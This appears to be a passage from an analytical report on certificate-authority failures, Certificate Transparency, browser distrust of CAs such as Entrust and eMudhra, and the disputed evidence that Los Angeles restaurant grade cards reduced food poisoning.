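Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most programs that look up domain names accept unlogged certificates, so Fina's would have worked in them even if it had kept them out of the logs, and nobody outside the company would have had anything to find. Fina wrote to Cloudflare that publishing the certificates was part of the error, and Cloudflare explained that it was the one thing Fina had done properly.

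### From faulty certificates to faulty paperwork

The kind of failure that people report has changed. Unmitigated Risk classes 21% of the incidents in 2019 and 60% of those in 2025 as governance failures, such as a CA breaking its own published policy or missing a disclosure deadline.

Governance failures can make up a larger share of the total without becoming more common. If CAs cut technical failures from 79 a year to 14 while governance failures stayed at 21, the governance share would rise from 21% to 60%. The Observatory's total has grown, so a drop in technical failures can't fully explain the shift, but technical faults have fallen as a share, and part of the shift is an improvement.

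Root programs have also added paperwork requirements, which give CAs more ways to make mistakes. Goodley (2026), in *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*, proposed that from April 2026 CAs in Microsoft's program disclose every incident on Bugzilla, including minor procedural ones. A rule like that increases the number of reports even if no CA behaves any worse.

One example of a governance failure came in July 2026, when HARICA (2026), a Greek CA, reported that all the website certificates it had issued since 15 June departed from its own published practice statement. It promised to replace and revoke them within five days. The company had missed the problem for about a month, until a third party compared the certificates with the statement.

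Ben Wilson, who manages Mozilla's CA program, has reviewed the reports twice. Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*, counted roughly 160 incidents in a year. Late revocation was first on his list, partly because some CAs had given an outdated address for problem reports, or had waited for an investigation to end before they started counting the time they had to revoke. Other CAs had left some of their roots out of their audits.

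Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, covered 141 incident reports, 76 of them still open. Few involved weak cryptography or recklessness. In the largest group, CAs had published information that did not match their own systems, such as a web address in a certificate that differed from the one they had disclosed. In another group, CAs had written rules into their policies but had not fully built them into the software that issues certificates. Wilson concluded that the main risk was shifting from manual errors to badly designed automation. His review is useful but gives only a rough picture, because he used AI to analyse the reports and help draft his post, and he looked only at Bugzilla's compliance category.

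If all 141 incidents date from those two months, the monthly rate would be five times that of the year to mid-2025. Wilson does not make that comparison, and some of the open reports may be older. Even a real increase could come from CAs disclosing more incidents.

Some of the new failures come from CT itself. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) reported that 16 CAs had mishandled a switch to new logs in one week. Their certificates were genuine, but some or all of the main browsers rejected them and warned visitors that the connection was not private.

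Kumar and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that constant attention to linters would teach CAs to pass the tests and neglect larger problems. Wilson's 2026 review describes a milder version of this problem. Several CAs ran linters that missed breaches of the Baseline Requirements, and people had expected the certificates to comply because a linter was in use. Incident reports are open to the same problem. Unmitigated Risk warns that a CA can say its monitoring detected no exploitation instead of admitting it was lucky, and so look more competent without changing anything.

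### How much credit belongs to the logs

There is no untreated group of CAs, so the closest comparison is between those that logged early and those that logged late. Kumar and colleagues name Let's Encrypt and Symantec as already logging certificates as they issued them. Let's Encrypt had almost no errors, while Symantec had errors in 0.8% of its certificates and was losing the trust of browsers. The two companies differ too much for us to isolate the effect of logging from their error rates.

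The timing doesn't support crediting CT either. The number of faulty certificates fell most steeply while logging was optional. It dropped by 88% between 2012 and 2015, and Chrome didn't announce its plan to require logging for all certificates until 2017. CAs were under some public scrutiny before then, though, because logs had existed since 2013, mostly filled with certificates that Google and others had found by searching the web.

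The Baseline Requirements, which the CA/Browser Forum adopted in 2011, offer a more ordinary explanation. Many of the rules that ZLint tests come from them, and CAs were still adapting their systems in 2012. One would therefore expect many errors in that first year and fewer in each year after it, with or without logs. Free checking tools arrived in 2016 and made compliance easier.

Certificate issuance then became more automated and more concentrated. A certificate authority (CA) that issues every certificate with the same software can correct a fault once for millions of customers. By September 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, four organisations accounted for 89% of unexpired certificates, including 47% from the operator of Let's Encrypt. The average certificate can improve greatly when customers move to a careful CA, even if no careless CA improves.

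The data may exaggerate the fall as well. Serrano and colleagues cite work by Gasser and others that found that certificates in CT logs were misconfigured less often than those collected by other means. If logs supplied a larger share of the later years' certificates, some of the decline in the table came from the change in source.

CT logs don't show whether the services that CAs run to tell browsers if a certificate has been revoked are slow or broken. Kumar and colleagues compared the speed of these services with the results of an earlier study. About 8% of queries took less than a tenth of a second in 2012, and about 33% did in 2017. This is weak evidence, because faster networks would have helped and the two studies measured from different places, but it suggests that CAs were getting better at some things for reasons unrelated to the logs.

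The argument in favour of CT is that it gave CAs a reason to look for their own mistakes. Serrano and colleagues point out that before CT, a CA could handle a badly formatted certificate privately. Afterwards a researcher might find it first, so it made sense for the CA to run a linter and report its own errors. Their figures fit this argument. CAs themselves reported 34 of the 146 incidents involving faulty certificate fields (23%), compared with 33 of the 233 other incidents (14%). But the researchers also note that root programs rarely punish faulty fields severely, so CAs risk least by reporting these mistakes.

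The logs seem to have worked best on CAs that somebody was already watching. Publicity alone was not enough to make the small CAs improve along with the large ones. Many small CAs were still making the same error in every certificate in 2017, and Fina was issuing certificates for names with spaces in them years later. Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) collected 597 Bugzilla reports from the period up to December 2021 and still saw a need for systematic improvement.

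None of these studies measures whether fewer people had their connections intercepted, the harm CT's designers had in mind after DigiNotar. Unmitigated Risk adds that nobody knows how many attackers gave up because a log would have recorded the attempt.

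## What happened to the authorities that browsers stopped trusting?

Symantec and Entrust sold their certificate customers to competitors after browsers decided to distrust them. Five days after a researcher reported its weak keys, eMudhra announced that it would leave the business. Distrust, a root program's decision to stop accepting some or all of a certificate authority's (CA's) certificates, is the most severe downgrade a CA can face. In these cases it drove the CAs out of the market instead of reforming them.

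### Distrust by date

The simplest way to distrust a CA is to delete its root certificate from the root store. Visitors to any website that uses the CA's certificates then see an error page, although the site's owner did nothing wrong. Deletion does more damage when the CA has more customers, so browser makers needed longer and more complicated timetables to punish large CAs than small ones.

Browsers can avoid most of the damage from distrusting a CA by accepting the certificates it has already issued and rejecting new ones. But they can't rely on the start date inside a certificate, because the CA writes it. Browser makers distrusted the Chinese CA WoSign in 2016 partly because it had backdated certificates.

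A log, rather than the CA, sets the date in an SCT, so Chrome's root program can choose a cut-off for a CA and have Chrome reject any certificate whose earliest SCT is later. For Entrust, the cut-off was the end of 11 November 2024. A website whose Entrust certificate had an SCT from 5 November could keep using it until it expired, up to 13 months later. If the certificate was first logged on 15 November, Chrome showed an error page from the start.

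*How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that this method became practical only recently. Until 2018, a certificate could last up to five years and CAs did not have to log every one, so browsers had no complete list of the certificates in use. The maximum lifetime fell to 398 days in 2020 and to 200 days in March 2026. Once the last certificate from before the cut-off has expired, a root program can delete the CA's root without breaking any site.

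A CA that wanted browsers to accept a certificate issued after the cut-off would need a log to sign a false date. There is no evidence that this has ever happened. If it did, browsers could require every signed certificate timestamp (SCT) to predate the cut-off, so that several logs would have to sign false dates.

A browser can also set the cut-off in the past. If attackers broke into a CA on 10 March and the CA found out on 1 April, the browser could set the cut-off at 9 March. It would still accept certificates from before the break-in but reject any the attackers might have made.

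Distrust by date makes it much less disruptive to punish a large CA. Chrome first used it in 2024, against the Austrian CA GLOBALTRUST and then Entrust. SSLMate had predicted that the Entrust distrust would be more disruptive than intended, but *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* reports no unexpected error pages from either distrust.

Browser makers may also be punishing CAs more often. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* lists 12 cases from 2011 to 2023, about one a year. From 2024 to 2026, Chrome sanctioned at least five CAs by setting cut-off dates. There are too few cases to conclude that the use of cut-off dates caused any increase, and Chrome launched its root program only in 2021.

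### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec, whose certificates millions of websites used. Symantec had repeatedly misissued certificates, broken industry standards and handled incidents badly. It had also relied on resellers to check whether applicants controlled their domain names. Comodo, now called Sectigo, stopped doing this after an attacker broke into several of its resellers in 2011 and obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype sites. Symantec continued, and SSLMate counts this among the reasons browsers stopped trusting it.

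Chrome could not yet use the dates in signed certificate timestamps. In April 2018 it began rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it rejected the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. Website owners had to replace unexpired certificates, and visitors saw errors if an owner missed the deadline.

By then Symantec had left the business. It agreed in August 2017 to sell its certificate operations to DigiCert, which took over that autumn. Rowley (2025), in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, recalled that Mozilla, as conditions of the handover, barred Symantec's leaders from taking part in the new business and required DigiCert to report publicly on moving customers off Symantec's systems.

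### Entrust, 2024 to 2025

Chrome decided in 2024 to stop trusting Entrust because of several failures rather than a single disaster. One was the late revocation of more than 26,000 misissued certificates, according to daily.dev's *WebPKI and You*. Website owners had four and a half months' notice. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) advised them to move to another certificate authority, and warned that renewing with Entrust just before the cut-off would only postpone the move. Mozilla and Apple also dropped Entrust in 2024, according to Codecraft Papers.

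Sectigo (2025) announced in January that it had bought Entrust's public certificate business, doubling the size of its own enterprise operations. The purchase covered less than the announcement suggested. Nick France of Sectigo explained in Rowley's thread that his company had acquired customers and contracts but no staff, systems or roots. Entrust became a reseller, taking orders on its own website for certificates issued by Sectigo and another CA, SSL.com. Another contributor noted that several former CAs had also become resellers.

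The thread also showed a weakness in distrusting CAs by date. The curl and Alpine Linux developers rely on Mozilla's list of roots but had given up trying to apply its cut-off dates, which exist only in Mozilla's own format. A plain list of roots has no place for the dates, so such software has to accept either all of a distrusted CA's certificates or none. Entrust could therefore keep issuing certificates from its old roots, and a contributor noticed in February 2025 that it was still doing so.

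The last step came after the older certificates had expired. Wilson (2026) announced in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* that Mozilla would end website trust in two Entrust roots and delete four more from Entrust's AffirmTrust brand.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

On 30 May 2025, Chrome's root program announced that it would stop trusting Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave almost the same reasons as for Entrust: compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress after incidents. Website owners had only two months' notice before the 31 July cut-off. Some of those affected were probably government bodies, because the names Google told owners to look for included that of Taiwan's cabinet.

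The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) required the two companies to keep following Chrome's rules until their roots left the store. If they did not, Chrome could remove the roots sooner or limit the names for which the companies could issue certificates.

### eMudhra and the removals of 2026

The eMudhra case was more urgent because anyone could have worked out its weak keys. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the eight certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. eMudhra had issued no website certificates under those keys, so blocking them broke nothing.

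Three days later Mozilla deleted the root above them from the list that other software copies, because some of that software can't block individual certificates. Mozilla warned that some servers would stop working for users of that software until the servers changed certificates. Users later complained that two Indian government websites would not load, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) lists both complaints as duplicates of the main case. Deleting even a small CA's root can thus cause trouble.

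On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to withdraw "voluntarily" from the global website certificate business. The business brought in about 1% of the company's revenue, which eMudhra said no longer justified the compliance burden and the attention, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reported that the company blamed the weak keys on a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse.

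eMudhra's shares fell 20% that day, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026). Losing 1% of revenue can't explain such a fall. Investors may have feared for the rest of the company, which also sells electronic signatures and identity checks.

Leaving did not end the sanctions. The Chrome Root Program still set a cut-off of 16 November for eMudhra's remaining root.

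Other roots lost browser trust in 2026 without any scandal. Chrome now requires CAs to use separate roots for website certificates, and DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) that three of its mixed-use roots would be removed on 1 July. Certificates issued before that date would keep working, just as Entrust's had. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA that did not meet the same rule, accepted a cut-off of 30 September instead of asking for an exemption or submitting a new root, according to an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla. Mozilla also ends website trust in any root whose key is more than 15 years old, according to its *Root CA Lifecycles*.

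Technical rules can be harsher on website owners than distrust is. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will reject ECDSA P-256 CA keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. This will also affect existing certificates, so owners have about three months to replace them.

A list that showed only which roots Chrome accepts would make Entrust's roots and DigiCert's old roots look alike. Anyone who wants to know whether a certificate authority did something wrong has to read the announcement.

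### Whether the warning signs were visible

Unmitigated Risk's Observatory counts 16 cases of distrust, 14 of which involved failures in how the certificate authority managed compliance. These failures range from negligence and incompetence to deliberately getting around the rules or arguing about them. Ten of the 16 cases followed a documented pattern of earlier incidents. The median time from first incident to distrust was 3.2 years.

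The first four cases in *Exploring Browser Distrust*, from 2011 to 2015, all involved certificates that someone used, or could have used, to impersonate websites or read encrypted traffic. Most of the later cases involved repeated rule-breaking. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* partly attributes this change to CT, which made a stolen CA key much less useful to an attacker.

The figures in Unmitigated Risk cover only CAs that browsers went on to distrust, so they don't establish its conclusion that distrust is largely predictable. Other CAs may have similar records and keep their place. Almost none of the error-prone small CAs in Kumar and colleagues' study, for instance, had faced any action. If 40 CAs had a similar pattern of incidents and browsers distrusted ten of them, the pattern would mean a one-in-four chance of distrust. That would be a useful warning, but it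 wouldn't make distrust largely predictable.

During the 3.2 years, root programs gave certificate authorities (CAs) time to improve, while users depended on CAs that were failing to improve.

### Did the punished CAs reform, and did the others take notice?

No CA is known to have regained Chrome's trust after Chrome set a date from which it would reject that CA's new certificates. In its announcements about Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Google explains how website owners should move to another CA, but sets no conditions for the distrusted CA's return.

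A distrusted CA also has little reason to try to regain trust. Its customers have to leave when their certificates expire, so after repairing its systems it would have to win them back from competitors. Symantec, Entrust and eMudhra all had other products to sell, so they could stay in business without certificates. A CA that sells only certificates would have more reason to reform, but it would need enough money to survive without new sales.

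The threat of distrust may still improve the remaining CAs, but there is little evidence that it does. A year after the Entrust announcement, Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* complained that some CAs were still repeating their own and each other's mistakes, giving superficial explanations and not making promised repairs. Late revocation, one of Entrust's failures, still came first on Wilson's list of problems in 2025.

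This evidence comes from incident reports, which record CAs' mistakes. A CA that read about Entrust and quietly fixed its own systems would not show up in them. Nobody appears to have compared the other CAs' records before and after browsers stopped trusting one, and rule changes in the same months would make the comparison hard to interpret.

### Why CAs revoke certificates late

Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA has 24 hours to revoke a certificate after the most serious problems, such as a stolen key, and five days after others. Revoking a certificate that a website is still using can take the site offline. The CA therefore has to choose between breaking the rule and harming customers because of its own mistake.

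Let's Encrypt faced this choice in 2020. On 29 February it found a bug in its software for checking CAA records, in which a domain's owner states which CAs may issue certificates for it. The bug affected more than 3 million certificates, and Let's Encrypt announced the same day that it would revoke them. By the deadline on 5 March it had revoked 1,706,505, but about a million remained, and it decided not to break the websites that were still using many of them. It publicly reported the delay before the deadline passed, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*.

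The remaining certificates had all expired or been revoked by 29 May. Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted 90 days, and 29 May was exactly 90 days after it found the bug, so they would all have expired by then even without further revocations.

No browser maker distrusted Let's Encrypt. Unmitigated Risk attributes this to Let's Encrypt's speed, its openness and a record without signs of systemic failure. If that is right, root programs judge how a CA responds to a broken rule as well as the breach itself. But they may just be lenient about lateness. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* reports that its writer, a former CA engineer, had never seen a root program impose any measure for lateness.

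DigiCert had a similar problem in July 2024, a month after Chrome's announcement about Entrust. Customers could prove they controlled a domain by adding a record to it, but one DigiCert system had sometimes left a required underscore out of the record. DigiCert had not stored which records were correct, so it set out to revoke all 83,267 certificates that relied on the method, according to BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*. It planned to finish within 24 hours but later allowed five more days. One customer went to court for a temporary restraining order, according to Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance*. What happened to Entrust may have influenced the original plan, although the rules already required revocation within 24 hours.

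Automation makes the choice easier. According to *Beyond Distrust*, another late revocation at Let's Encrypt led to ACME Renewal Information, an extension of the ACME protocol, which software uses to request and renew certificates. The extension lets a CA signal that a certificate needs replacing early, so a website that uses it can get a new certificate before the CA revokes the old one, without anyone having to answer an urgent email.

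### Letting certificates expire

Even prompt revocation has limited effect, because much software never checks for it. A shorter lifetime takes effect in any program that checks a certificate's expiry date. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum agreed to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages, according to Unmitigated Risk. If a fault is equally likely to be discovered on any day of a certificate's life, the certificate has on average half its lifetime left at that point.

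| In force from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left when a fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) examines a related problem, in which an outsider holds a working key for someone else's website. This can happen when a company sells its domain name but keeps the certificate. The paper estimates that cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 90 would reduce such access by 75%, almost in proportion to the 77% cut in lifetime.

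The Baseline Requirements do not oblige authorities to revoke very short-lived certificates, such as the ones from Let's Encrypt that last about six days. If Let's Encrypt finds a fault in one, it can wait for the certificate to expire, and the website stays online as long as its software can fetch a replacement.

Shorter lifetimes also speed up distrust by date. Once certificates last at most 47 days, all those issued before a cut-off will expire within 47 days of it, whereas Entrust's could last 13 months. Users will depend on the failing CA for less time, but website owners will have less time to find another, which will be hardest for those who still install certificates by hand. Root programs could offset this by announcing the cut-off further in advance.

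The new limits apply only to websites' certificates. A CA's own certificates last for years, so browser makers would still have had to block eMudhra's eight weak keys themselves.

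## Did restaurant grades make food safer?

Restaurant grades are easier to study than browser rules because some places adopted them and others did not. The best-known result is from 2003, when the economists Jin and Leslie concluded that Los Angeles County's grade cards had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since then. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. Campaigners have used a similar figure. CityHealth's *Restaurant Grading*, a guide for US policymakers, gives a 13.1% fall in Los Angeles hospital admissions as a reason to adopt grades. Inspection scores in Los Angeles rose, but the evidence that the cards reduced illness is much weaker.

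### The 1998 cards and inspection scores

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined the results of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' quarterly revenue and with hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999.

From 16 January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card at its next inspection. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and where display wasn't compulsory, an owner could choose not to display a B. The share of sampled restaurants in places with compulsory display rose from 5% in the first quarter of 1998 to 80% in the fourth. Jin and Leslie found no link between when a city made display compulsory and the revenue or past scores of its restaurants, and attributed the differences in timing to bureaucratic delay.

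The average score rose from about 75 in the spring of 1997 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but Jin and Leslie attributed only 4.4 of those points to compulsory grade cards. In July 1997 the county had stopped inspectors from deducting points for their overall impression of a restaurant. That raised scores by about 8 points, presumably without making kitchens cleaner, and another scoring change in March 1998 added 2.3. Where display was voluntary, the cards raised scores by 3.3 points.

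The 4.4-point estimate rests on a weak comparison. Every restaurant in the county received a card at its first inspection after the start date, so Jin and Leslie mostly compared restaurants with their own past. The estimate would therefore also include the effect of anything else that made owners more careful in 1998, such as the television footage of dirty kitchens.

Inspectors may also have become more generous. After the cards began, scores of exactly 90, the lowest A, became far more common, and Jin and Leslie suspected that inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare some restaurants a B. They therefore looked at deductions for building faults, such as poor ventilation or greasy walls, because an inspector who ignored an old fault of this kind would risk a colleague noticing it on the next visit. These deductions fell by 19%.

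Jin and Leslie also found, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), that the cards improved hygiene even though many restaurants already had a reputation to protect, either because they belonged to a chain or because they relied on repeat customers. That result also comes from inspection scores, but hospital admissions offered a check that did not depend on inspectors.

### The triple difference

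Jin and Leslie counted admissions for illnesses that come from food in more than 90% of cases, such as salmonella poisoning. They used all other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. In the formula below, F and D are the average logarithms of admissions for food poisoning and for other digestive disorders, respectively. LA is Los Angeles County, and CA is the rest of California.

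Food effect = (F in LA after − F in LA before) − (F in CA after − F in CA before)

Digestive effect = (D in LA after − D in LA before) − (D in CA after − D in CA before)

Grading effect = food effect − digestive effect

The grading effect is how much more food poisoning fell in Los Angeles than elsewhere, after subtracting any change in general digestive admissions specific to Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie's yearly totals are enough to estimate it roughly.

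| Average admissions per year | 1995–1997 | 1998–1999 | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning, Los Angeles | 412 | 330 | −0.223 |
| Food poisoning, rest of California | 639 | 628 | −0.018 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | 56,896 | 61,110 | +0.071 |
| Other digestive, rest of California | 133,406 | 146,800 | +0.096 |

(−0.223 + 0.018) − (0.071 − 0.096) = −0.205 + 0.025 = −0.18

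A change of −0.18 in the logarithm is a fall of about a sixth. Jin and Leslie's own, more detailed equation used monthly data for 57 postal areas and the share of each area's population living under compulsory or voluntary display. Their estimates were −0.22 for compulsory display, a fall of 20%, and −0.21 for voluntary display.

Each estimate had a standard error of 0.04, meaning it would typically stray from the true value by about that much by chance. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which gives a range of −0.14 to −0.30 for compulsory display. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that result. But the numbers of patients were small. Los Angeles had 54 fewer admissions for food poisoning in 1998 than in 1997, and 42 fewer again in 1999.

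Hospital admissions could have fallen without any restaurant becoming cleaner, if diners had moved to the cleaner ones. Supermarkets also received grade cards, so meals at home might have become safer. Jin and Leslie tried to separate these possibilities by tracking how much diners spent at restaurants with high and low scores. They estimated that the risk had fallen by similar amounts for meals at home and in restaurants, and concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

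### An outbreak that began before the cards

Ho and colleagues took up the question while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for King County, which includes Seattle. They had planned to measure success by hospital admissions, but found that admissions varied so much by chance that a trial could easily miss even a 20% fall. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports of food-borne illness that California law requires from doctors and laboratories. Those reports cover many more people than the hospital data. In the late 1990s Los Angeles averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year but only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella.

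In the longer record, Los Angeles admissions peaked in 1994, a year before Jin and Leslie's data began, and were already falling when the cards arrived. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch seem to have been the main cause of the Southern Californian salmonella outbreak. Health officials in five southern counties had seen illnesses from contaminated eggs rise by 700% to 1,782% over six years. Producers responded with testing and vaccination, and the counties warned people about raw eggs. Northern California had no overall increase, so it had no outbreak to recover from.

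Salmonella accounted for 61% of the food-poisoning admissions in Jin and Leslie's data, so the end of the salmonella outbreak had a large effect on the total. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, recovered from the outbreak just as Los Angeles did.

| Salmonella cases reported per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
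| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the first year of the cards, the rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test that treated the other southern counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998. In fact, San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and the rest had no grades at the time. With their version of the data, Jin and Leslie's equation gave coefficients of −0.31 for compulsory display and −0.27 for voluntary display in Los Angeles, compared with −0.28 and −0.32 in the other southern counties.

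The outbreak also suggests a different reading of Jin and Leslie's finding about home cooking. If contaminated eggs were leaving the food supply, meals at home and in restaurants would both have become safer, regardless of the grades restaurants posted.

### The missing term

Ho and colleagues found a second fault, in Jin and Leslie's equation. A full triple difference lets food poisoning and other digestive disorders follow separate paths over time, both in Los Angeles and in the comparison area. Jin and Leslie's equation allowed this in Los Angeles but gave both the same path in the comparison area, because it lacked an interaction term, a variable that would have let food poisoning change differently from other digestive disorders after 1998.

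The damage is easiest to see when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. After the cards began, the logarithm of food-poisoning admissions there fell by 0.19, while that of other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. An equation with one shared path splits the difference and treats both as having fallen by 0.05. The sums then go as follows:

- Food poisoning fell by 0.20 in Los Angeles and supposedly by 0.05 elsewhere, a difference of −0.15.
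- Other digestive admissions rose by 0.09 in Los Angeles and supposedly fell by 0.05 elsewhere, a difference of +0.14.
- Subtracting gives a grading effect of about −0.28, a fall of roughly a quarter.

With separate paths, food poisoning fell by 0.19 in both places, other digestive admissions rose by almost the same amount in both, and the grading effect is 0.02, or practically nothing. The shared path also made the estimates look more certain than they were. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the equation gave false positives between 22% and 51% of the time, depending on the years covered, compared with about 5% for a sound test.

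The table gives Ho and colleagues' estimates for Los Angeles, with standard errors in brackets.

| Equation and comparison area | Years | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equation, rest of California | 1995–1999 | −0.31 (0.07) | −0.27 (0.08) |
| Term added, rest of California | 1995–1999 | −0.20 (0.08) | −0.15 (0.09) |
| Term added, rest of California | 1993–2009 | −0.13 (0.06) | −0.09 (0.10) |
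| Term added, campylobacter included, rest of California | 1995–1999 | −0.10 (0.08) | −0.11 (0.10) |
| Term added, rest of Southern California | 1995–1999 | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.06 (0.11) |
| Term added, rest of Southern California | 1993–2009 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.07 (0.12) |

Adding the term does not by itself remove the effect. When Los Angeles is compared with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, the estimated effect of compulsory display is still −0.20, close to the published figure and to the rough calculation from the yearly totals. The effect disappears only when the analysis also accounts for the salmonella outbreak. This can be done by comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours, which had the same outbreak, or by counting campylobacter, a common bacterium that Jin and Leslie left out, so that salmonella makes up less of the total.

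The estimates of zero do not prove that grades had no effect, because a standard error of 0.10 is consistent with anything from a fall of 18% to a rise of 22%. Over the longer period, the range for compulsory display runs from about −0.15 to +0.21, which rules out a 20% fall but not a 10% one. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's findings on inspection scores and customer demand, and said they had no evidence against them.

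### Jin and Leslie's reply

Jin and Leslie replied to the critique in 2019. They maintained that food-poisoning admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California after the cards began. The fall was pronounced compared with central and Northern California but not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

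If that is right, the placebo test would show an effect in the southern counties because grading in Los Angeles really did affect them. Comparing Los Angeles with those counties would then hide the benefit of the cards. Such spillovers are possible, since a restaurant chain may apply one hygiene standard across the region, and an owner in Orange County who had seen the hidden-camera footage might have expected grades to arrive there next.

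In their reply, Jin and Leslie also defended their original design, according to *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019). They accepted that results with the missing term were "more trustworthy", but pointed out that the effect of compulsory display on food poisoning remained significant. They tested whether any comparison area had followed a different trend from Los Angeles before 1998 and found no significant difference. They also objected to counting campylobacter, arguing that it rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants and follows its own trend.

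Handan-Nader and Ho answered that the test of earlier trends had started in 1995 and so missed the peak of the outbreak. When they added 1993 and 1994, the trend in Los Angeles before the cards clearly differed from the one in Northern California, but not from the one in the rest of Southern California. On campylobacter, they cited research that traced nearly half of laboratory-confirmed cases to poultry and other food eaten in restaurants.

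Their case against spillovers rests partly on distance and timing. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. The effect of the cards should also have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles and reached other counties later, but Jin and Leslie's equation showed an effect of the same size across the region within the first quarter of 1998. An effect that fast is hard to believe, because Jin and Leslie's own figures show that Los Angeles restaurants had no card on 85% of the days they were in business that quarter.

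The decline had also started in 1994, four years before grading began, so spillovers from grading cannot explain its start. It was largely confined to salmonella. Handan-Nader and Ho looked at the other main causes of food poisoning and found no drop specific to Los Angeles around 1998, except in E. coli admissions, which had already been on a different trend there. Cleaner restaurant kitchens should have reduced several kinds of infection, whereas safer eggs would mainly have reduced salmonella.

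Both sides agree that food poisoning fell more in Los Angeles than in Northern California. Even in Handan-Nader and Ho's rerun with the missing term and the two extra years, the estimate for compulsory display against Northern California is −0.25, with a standard error of 0.09. Both also agree that food poisoning fell about as much in the southern counties that had made no change as it did in Los Angeles. They disagree about the cause, and the outbreak is the better explanation because it accounts for when the fall began, where it happened and which infection it involved. Nobody has established how much the cards contributed, if anything. Jin and Leslie acknowledged that media attention, political pressure and educational efforts could have affected the results, and the county introduced a new certification programme along with the grades.

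### A randomised trial in Seattle

The trial that had led Ho and colleagues to the Los Angeles data went ahead in Seattle and King County. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every area eventually receives the new policy, in random order. Areas still waiting for grades serve as the comparison for areas that already have them. An outbreak could still occur in one area by chance, but outbreaks would not systematically occur in areas with grades or end just as grades began.

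According to Handan-Nader and Ho, the researchers in the trial measured reported illnesses instead of hospital admissions, which are much rarer. The trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% drop in illness from grades, but the researchers found no evidence of any health benefit.

This is the strongest design applied to the question so far, although the researchers who ran the study also dispute the Los Angeles result, and in 2019 they cited their study as an unpublished manuscript. It is good evidence against an effect as large as 20%. A 5% fall would have been much harder to detect, and in a city with many thousands of cases a year, even that might be worth the cost of printing grade cards.

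### New York City and other US evidence

New York City began posting letter grades in July 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared the city's salmonella rate with that of the rest of New York state from 2006 to 2010 and from 2011 to 2015. It used a segmented regression, which fits separate trend lines to the years before and after a policy and compares their slopes. After grading began, the city's rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. After five years at that pace, the city would have about 24% fewer cases than it otherwise would.

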